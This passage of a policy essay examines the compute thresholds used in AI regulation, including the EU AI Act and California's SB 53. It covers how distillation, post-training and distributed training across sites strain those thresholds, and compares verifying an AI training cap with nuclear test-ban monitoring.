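In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large one. The student can acquire much of the large model's skill with a fraction of the compute. Suppose the large model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and has 200 billion active parameters. Generating a trillion tokens with it takes two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a 30-billion-parameter student on ten trillion tokens, including the trillion generated ones, takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the European rules, the student's total is 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because the developer need not count the training of the large model. If the generated text is public, the total drops to 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

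If developers had to count the large model's training, almost any small model trained on chatbot output would inherit the total of the biggest model in the world, and the threshold would no longer separate large developers from small ones. But leaving it out means the count includes only the computation a developer used to train the small model, which can be far less than the computation on which that model's abilities depend.

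Post-training can change a model greatly with little extra compute. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, using about 5 per cent as many chip-hours as V3 had taken. R1 rivalled the best models of early 2025 at mathematics and programming. If another company had done the same work on V3, the compute used would have been far below the one-third threshold in the European guidelines. The European Commission calls that threshold indicative and says it matters more whether the modification significantly changed the model's capabilities or risks. It could therefore still have treated that company as the new model's developer, even if the company had relied on the threshold alone and expected no duties.

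The one-third rule has another gap, because it applies to each modification separately. If three companies in turn each added 30 per cent to the compute of the model they received, the last version would have used 2.2 times the original compute, yet each company would have stayed below the one-third limit.

Large developers have also moved computation from initial training to post-training. In September 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally less capable model. Epoch argued that this was because OpenAI could improve a smaller model faster by scaling up its post-training than by building another very large one. OpenAI had published neither figure, and Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again. A more capable model can therefore have used less training compute than a less capable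 one, though this does not mean that compute has stopped mattering.

Users can add computation after training ends. If a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 100,000 tokens of reasoning on a hard problem instead of 1,000, it performs about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations instead of 2 × 10¹⁴ and may solve a problem it would otherwise fail. This computation does not count toward the training total unless the developer later trains on the answers. A threshold on training compute therefore cannot limit how capable a model becomes when someone runs it on many chips.

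### The case for thresholds

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler made an early case for using training compute in regulation. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. It is easier to measure than capabilities, and outsiders can check it to some extent from the hardware used. It also tends to rise with capability, and because large runs are expensive, a high threshold does not affect most companies. They concluded that regulators should use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination, but should not use it alone to decide which safety measures a developer must take.

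The European rules follow this advice fairly closely. The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities but considers it the most suitable measure at present. A developer can contest a false positive, and the Commission can correct a false negative by designating a model below the line. The Commission explained in an earlier set of questions and answers that the Act set the line at 10²⁵ to capture the most advanced models, and that a run of that size cost tens of millions of euros. At two dollars per chip-hour, the 5.6 million chip-hours calculated above would cost about $11 million, so more developers can already afford a run of that size.

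The largest developers' head start is also a reason to worry less about models that fall below the threshold as algorithms improve. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that better algorithms help the largest developers too. These developers will usually discover a dangerous capability first, which gives regulators and defenders some time to prepare before smaller developers can reproduce it. On this view, a threshold that catches only the leaders still provides a warning. But a warning is useful only if there is some defence to prepare, and a capability that helps someone make a biological weapon may be just as dangerous when smaller developers reproduce it later.

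### Criticism and alternatives

Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds in their current form would probably fail to reduce risk. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in September 2024, he similarly argued that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. One version of that bill, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have partly addressed these objections by letting a new state office reset the compute threshold from 2027 and by setting a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning a covered model.

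The laws that passed also provide for revision. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the European thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for reasons such as better algorithms. SB 53 calls for an annual review of its definitions, and according to the law firm ZwillGen, it anticipates later legislation whose scope does not depend on computing power alone. The California legislature found that models "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

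Governments disagree more about what the threshold is for than about whether to revise it, and its purpose determines whether it should go up or down. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the European threshold, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), citing an internal note, lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. If the purpose is to catch the few most advanced models, the threshold has to rise as the leading developers use more compute. The Commission's guidelines fit that purpose, because under them "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level of capability. But a regulator worried about a particular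 dangerous capability has to lower the threshold, because reaching that capability takes less compute over time.

Lowering the threshold indefinitely would not work either. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a cap that starts at MIRI's 10²⁴ operations would have to drop to 1.2 × 10²² after four years to keep covering that capability. If it falls sixfold each year, the cap would have to drop to 7.7 × 10²⁰, which a single H100 chip could perform in about 18 days. Nobody could enforce a cap that low without supervising ordinary small computers. To slow this fall, MIRI's draft would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms. That is consistent, but governments would have to police research as well as chips, and researchers can test many ideas on modest hardware.

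*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) proposes regulating companies instead of individual models. The rules could apply based on a company's annual spending on AI research and development. This would cover a leading company's small models and experiments as well as its largest run, and a company could not escape its duties by switching from training to post-training. It would miss a small company that distilled a capable model cheaply. SB 53 already uses part of this approach by setting a revenue threshold. But a company has the full set of duties only if it exceeds both the revenue and compute thresholds, so the revenue threshold narrows the law's reach instead of extending it to companies that stay below the compute threshold.

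Regulators could also base duties on what a model can do. SB 53 takes a step toward this by requiring large developers to define and assess their own capability thresholds. Capability is a more direct measure of danger than the number of operations used in training, but developers can test it only once a model is at least partly trained, and tests may miss abilities that emerge later with better instructions or more computation. Compute thresholds are therefore most useful at the start of training, when regulators can use them to decide which developers to watch, and least useful for deciding whether a finished model is safe.

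### A physical line and a numerical one

The zero-yield standard sets its limit at criticality, a physical condition that means the same now as it did in 1960 and that better weapon design can't change. An AI model undergoes no comparable change when its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. A model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP will be practically identical to one trained with 1.01 × 10²⁵, and lawmakers could just as reasonably have set the threshold at 2 × 10²⁵.

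The compute threshold is nevertheless easier to apply in one respect, because a developer's records show how many chips it used and for how long, while the states that argue about zero yield have no measurements from one another's test tunnels. But a given amount of compute becomes a less reliable indicator of danger each year. The proposed one-gram limit for nuclear experiments would also be arbitrary, but the energy released by a gram of TNT will not grow as physicists learn more.

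Better computer models let a weapons laboratory learn more from a subcritical experiment than it could in the 1960s, so even a physical line does not fix how useful the permitted work is. But a chain reaction that dies out still cannot produce a large nuclear explosion, whereas AI developers can now train systems below a given compute threshold that match those that once required far more compute than the threshold allows.

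The Los Alamos hydronuclear experiments are therefore a fair parallel in some ways for AI training runs below a compute threshold. In both cases, people could do useful work by keeping it small enough to fall outside a definition, and they had some room to interpret that definition themselves. American officials decided what counted as a test, and AI developers today initially decide which operations to count.

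The parallel is misleading in other respects. The American government had made a promise and hid its experiments, while a developer who trains a model below 10²⁵ FLOP has usually promised nothing and may sell the model openly. The experiments also could not give the laboratory a new boosted weapon, whereas a small training run produces a complete model that people can use immediately and copy.

A treaty with a cap like MIRI's would make AI training more like nuclear testing. States would then have a commitment they could break, and a run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP could be lawful and still valuable. Negotiators would also have to agree on what counts towards the total, including whether to count the training of a large model that a smaller one learned from. Otherwise, a government could stay within the cap by privately interpreting the rules in its own favour, as Washington did in 1959.

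## AI training runs spread over many sites

A cap on training compute would work only if monitors could find the runs that exceed it. For now the largest runs are easy to find, because they take place in a few enormous data centres. That could change with newer methods, described in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), that let a developer train one model on chips in several distant places over fairly slow connections. Distributed training is the closest AI equivalent to decoupling a nuclear test in an underground cavity, because each site looks much smaller than the whole run.

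### Why chips normally have to be close together

A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers divide it among many chips, which pass intermediate results to each other. Developers also run several copies of the model at once, each on different text. At each step, every copy computes how its parameters should change, and the copies average these changes so that they stay identical. The next step cannot begin until the averaging is finished.

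AI training takes very fast connections between chips. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report that chips in the same machine exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and machines in the same data centre tens of gigabytes. An internet connection carries perhaps hundreds of megabits a second, roughly a thousand times less than the link between machines in a data centre. Messages over the internet also take tens or hundreds of milliseconds to arrive, instead of a few microseconds.

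One broken chip can stop the whole run because every copy of the model waits for all the others. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

A model with 10 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes, and sending it over a connection of one gigabit a second takes 160 seconds. The American company Prime Intellect trained a model of this size, INTELLECT-1, over the internet in 2024, and each step took about 23 seconds of computing. If its sites had exchanged 20 gigabytes over such a connection after every step, the chips would have been idle seven-eighths of the time. Larger models and slower connections make exchanging data after every step impractical. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like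 DeepSeek's V3 this way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years.

### Exchanging updates less often

The obvious remedy is to let each site train alone for many steps before it talks to the others. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed a version of this at Google DeepMind that works well for language models. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ, and trains its own copy on its own share of the text for, say, 500 steps. Each site then works out how far its copy has moved, and the sites average the differences:

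Δ = average over all sites of (θ at the start − θ at that site now).

In the simplest version, the shared model becomes θ − ηΔ, where η sets the size of the update. DiLoCo also carries over part of the previous updates, which improves the result. Every site then receives the new shared model and starts the next round.

For the model with 10 billion parameters, an exchange of 160 seconds once every 500 steps costs 0.32 seconds a step, or 1.4 per cent of a 23-second step. (The cost doubles if a site has to send its own update and receive the shared one over the same link.)

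Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo mainly on a small model with 150 million parameters. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. With eight sites and 128 exchanges in total, DiLoCo reached 15.02. Conventional training that used the same compute and took the same time reached 15.30, although it exchanged data 500 times as often. A third model used the same compute to take eight times as many steps. It had the best result, 14.72, but took eight times as long to train. Their largest model had only 400 million parameters, so these results did not show that DiLoCo would work at a useful size.

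Adding sites has a cost that faster connections do not remove, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI cites later experiments in which going from one site to eight hurt performance as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase cost the same, a run on n sites would need

f(n) = 1.5^(log₈ n)

times the compute of a run in one place. That is 2.25 times for 64 sites and about six times for 10,000. The second figure is a long extrapolation, and newer methods may do better or worse.

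Other improvements reduce the amount of data in each exchange. SparseLoCo, which is based on DiLoCo, divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block, with two bits for the value of each change and 12 for its position. Each block therefore takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each site stores the changes it did not send and adds them to later updates.

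Google has also removed the need for all sites to finish a round together. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a central program waits only for a minimum number of sites and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. Google simulated 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year. Dividing the chips into 16 independent groups, instead of training them as a single group, raised the share of their time spent on useful work from 40 to 86 per cent. Large companies therefore have a reason to use the method even inside one data centre.

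### What the published runs achieved

The table lists the main runs that trained a language model from scratch across separate sites connected over the internet. The compute figures are calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Run | Parameters | Participants | Training compute (FLOP) | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | up to 14 at a time | 6 × 10²² | chips computing 82% of the time |
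| Consilience | 40 billion | approved participants only | 2.9 × 10²³ | none found |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | up to 20 at a time | 4.8 × 10²³ | chips computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 330 over 40 days | 2.6 × 10²² | 63% of a data centre's output for the same computing power |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these runs. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could take part, and at least 70 participants did at some point. A program tested whether each participant's update improved the model's predictions, and a blockchain handled the rewards. The sites alternated between training for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for 70 seconds.

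Those 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the connection speeds Lidin and colleagues report. By their compression figures, each site had to download about 37 gigabytes from the other 19 in every round. At the stated limit of 500 megabits a second, that would take ten minutes, so the actual connections were probably faster.

Covenant-72B answered 67.1 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a model of similar size trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 per cent. Consilience scored 24.2 per cent, about what guessing would give. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. The result still shows that training over the internet can produce a working model of this size, which was doubtful when the best earlier example had 10 billion parameters.

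Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis Research instead split their model, Pluralis-8B, into seven stages, so that each participant held only part of it and could use an ordinary consumer graphics card. Participants joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. The run was 63 per cent as efficient as training in a data centre, so it needed about 1.6 times as much computing power.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over many sites, because most of the work is generating attempts at problems, and the machines doing this rarely need to communicate. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* announced such a run, open to contributions from anyone, with a 32-billion-parameter model. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes took part, and generating the attempts used four times as much compute as updating the model. But Prime Intellect, which specialises in distributed training, chose a centralised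 setting for its next and larger run, INTELLECT-3.

### How far internet runs trail the largest ones

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest data-centre runs. Internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for the leading developers. If both rates continued, the gap would close after

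log 1,000 / log (20/5) ≈ 5 years,

and Epoch AI gives five and a half. It does not expect this to happen by 2030, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at its peak. A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin's could manage about 3 × 10²⁷.

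Covenant-72B does not change this estimate much. Its training finished after Epoch AI wrote, but the compute it used falls within the range that Epoch AI gave for the earlier runs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (June 2026) still called it the largest model from this kind of network known to its authors. Covenant-72B's training compute was about a twentieth of the European threshold. Under the draft treaty by MIRI's researchers, the model's organisers would have had to report the run but could have carried it out.

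### Why distribution is no sign of concealment

The most powerful developers also spread training over several sites, and they advertise it. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* announced that the company had connected two AI data centres to train new models on a larger scale. The centres are about 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, and a dedicated fibre-optic network joins them. Nvidia has trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. When Google tested the same method on its Gemma 4 models, the average benchmark score was 64.1 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent for conventional training.

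These companies are mainly short of electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that five gigawatts are hard to supply in one place and easier to find across several counties or states. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a ten-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, though Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first.

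A monitor could easily find such sites, since each would use about as much power as a city. Spreading a training run over many sites makes monitoring harder only when the sites are small enough to be mistaken for something else. Even then, a company or a group of volunteers may have ordinary reasons to spread out a run, such as access to cheap spare chips.

### What monitors could observe

Chips are the best place to start, because few companies can make advanced ones and a training run needs many. An H100 running at half its peak speed performs about 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time takes about 26,000 H100s. Governments could keep a register of chip sales and locations and have inspectors check it.

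But the register would have to be very accurate. Epoch AI estimates that the world had computing power equal to 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If the register missed 1 per cent of that, the unregistered chips could perform 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, enough for 600 training runs at the 10²⁴-operation limit in MIRI's draft.

Power use is hard to disguise at a large site. A site with 26,000 chips draws about 36 megawatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the server and the cooling. Grid operators would know about a load that size, and satellites can photograph the cooling equipment. But observers can't tell from power use what the chips are doing. Companies use the same chips to answer millions of users' questions, and a reinforcement-learning run consists largely of the same kind of work.

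Network traffic is a weaker sign of multi-site training than it used to be. In Google's simulation, conventional training across eight data centres needed 198 gigabits a second, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84. Ordinary cloud services also move data between sites at the lower rate, so traffic could support an existing suspicion but would rarely be enough to create one.

To learn what the chips are computing, monitors need the developer's records. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) was an early proposal for checking them. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove to inspectors how it had produced that snapshot, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up an unregistered stock. An inspector who found a snapshot that matched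 no declared run would have evidence of a violation. This could also work at a distributed site. Each site holds a complete copy of the model with DiLoCo and only one stage of it with the Pluralis method, but the developer would have to explain either one to an inspector who found it.

Researchers have since worked out more ways to check, but governments have not put a full system into use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) described six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The paper concluded that states could eventually verify an agreement this way, but that many of the technologies had yet to be built or seriously tested. This conclusion applies to work that uses thousands of advanced chips,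 not to much smaller runs.

Whistleblowers matter most where instruments are weakest, because an employee may know that a run is forbidden even when its power use and network traffic look normal. Under the CTBT, a state could not request an inspection based on such a report alone, but negotiators of an AI treaty would have good reason to allow it.

### How distribution compares with decoupling

Both techniques weaken the signal at the place a monitor is watching, and both cost the user something. The size of the effect can even be similar. If a run on n sites needs f(n) times the compute, each site is smaller than a single data centre for the same run by a factor of

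n / f(n).

This is about 5 for eight sites and about 28 for 64 sites. Cavities in hard rock have weakened the signals of chemical explosions by factors of 20 to 40.

Conducting a nuclear test in a cavity reduces the whole seismic signal, wherever the seismometer stands. Spreading a training run over many sites reduces only the signal from each site, and the run needs more chips and electricity in total, 2.25 times as much with 64 sites. Spreading the run could therefore help a developer avoid notice by satellites, but it would leave a larger gap in the chip register.

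Time also favours the monitors of AI. A nuclear explosion is over in less than a second, and a station that is out of service at that moment misses it. A training run lasts for weeks, in buildings that stay where they are. If monitors have a probability p of discovering a run in any one week, their chance over n weeks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

provided that the weeks are independent. A 10 per cent chance each week becomes 75 per cent over 13 weeks. The same formula applies to sites. If each of 20 sites had a 5 per cent chance of giving the run away, the chance that at least one did would be 64 per cent. Spreading out a run makes it safer from discovery only if the risk at each site falls faster than the number of sites grows. That is far from certain, because every site needs people who run it and may talk.

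In other ways, nuclear testing is much easier to monitor than AI training. Seismic waves cross borders, so the IMS can record them worldwide without the tester's consent. AI has no comparable network. Private groups such as Epoch AI estimate the size of the largest data centres, but no international body collects such data continuously or can demand an explanation. Most of the useful measurements would also require the host's consent, as placing neutron detectors in a test tunnel would.

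Radioactive xenon can show that an explosion was nuclear, but a training run gives off only heat, which any busy computer produces. When the run ends, the developer can copy the model to a few disks and use the chips for lawful work the next day. Monitors who arrive late might find only records, witnesses or the model itself.

Monitors with access to chips and records could therefore have a better chance of catching a forbidden training run than seismologists have of identifying a muffled explosion of a few hundred tons. If monitors lack that access, a well-built seismic network is far better than any method available for monitoring AI training.

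### What happens as the banned run gets smaller

The next table shows how many H100 chips a run needs if it lasts 90 days and takes place at one site.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chips | Power | Share of the world's AI computing power, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 26,000 | 36 megawatts | 1 in 600 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,600 | 3.6 megawatts | 1 in 6,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 260 | 360 kilowatts | 1 in 60,000 |
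| 10²³ | 26 | 36 kilowatts | 1 in 600,000 |
| 10²² | 3 | 4 kilowatts | 1 in 6 million |

Splitting a 10²⁶ FLOP training run among many sites would not help a violator much. With 64 sites, the run would need nearly 60,000 chips, and each site would still have more than 900. The violator would have to obtain all those chips without a seller or employee revealing it or the register showing it.

The middle of the table is harder because many universities and companies could own 260 chips for ordinary work. Monitors would face the same problem as seismologists looking for a small explosion among many small earthquakes. The lower the limit, the more lawful installations monitors would have to examine for each forbidden one.

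The smallest training runs do not need to be distributed, just as a nuclear test measured in kilograms needs no cavity. A run on three chips fits inside one server. People do train small models over the internet, but for other reasons. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a two-billion-parameter model trained on 16 separate chips, each with less memory than an H100, using a method meant for people without access to better hardware.

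MIRI's draft treaty is meant to cover small runs by requiring any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a registered, monitored facility. This fits the treaty's low cap, but it would bring a great many ordinary computer rooms under international inspection. Monitoring a few hundred large sites could be enough for a treaty with a cap of 10²⁶.

As better algorithms force the cap down, monitors would also have to move down the table, by about one row every two years if the compute needed falls threefold a year. Faster chips make monitoring harder still, because each run then needs fewer of them. Epoch AI concludes that if enforcement depends on finding large data centres, distributed projects limit how small a model regulators can control. To control smaller models, governments would need to know where nearly all advanced chips are and what they are computing, and they would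 need this monitoring in place before the cap fell to the level of a single server.
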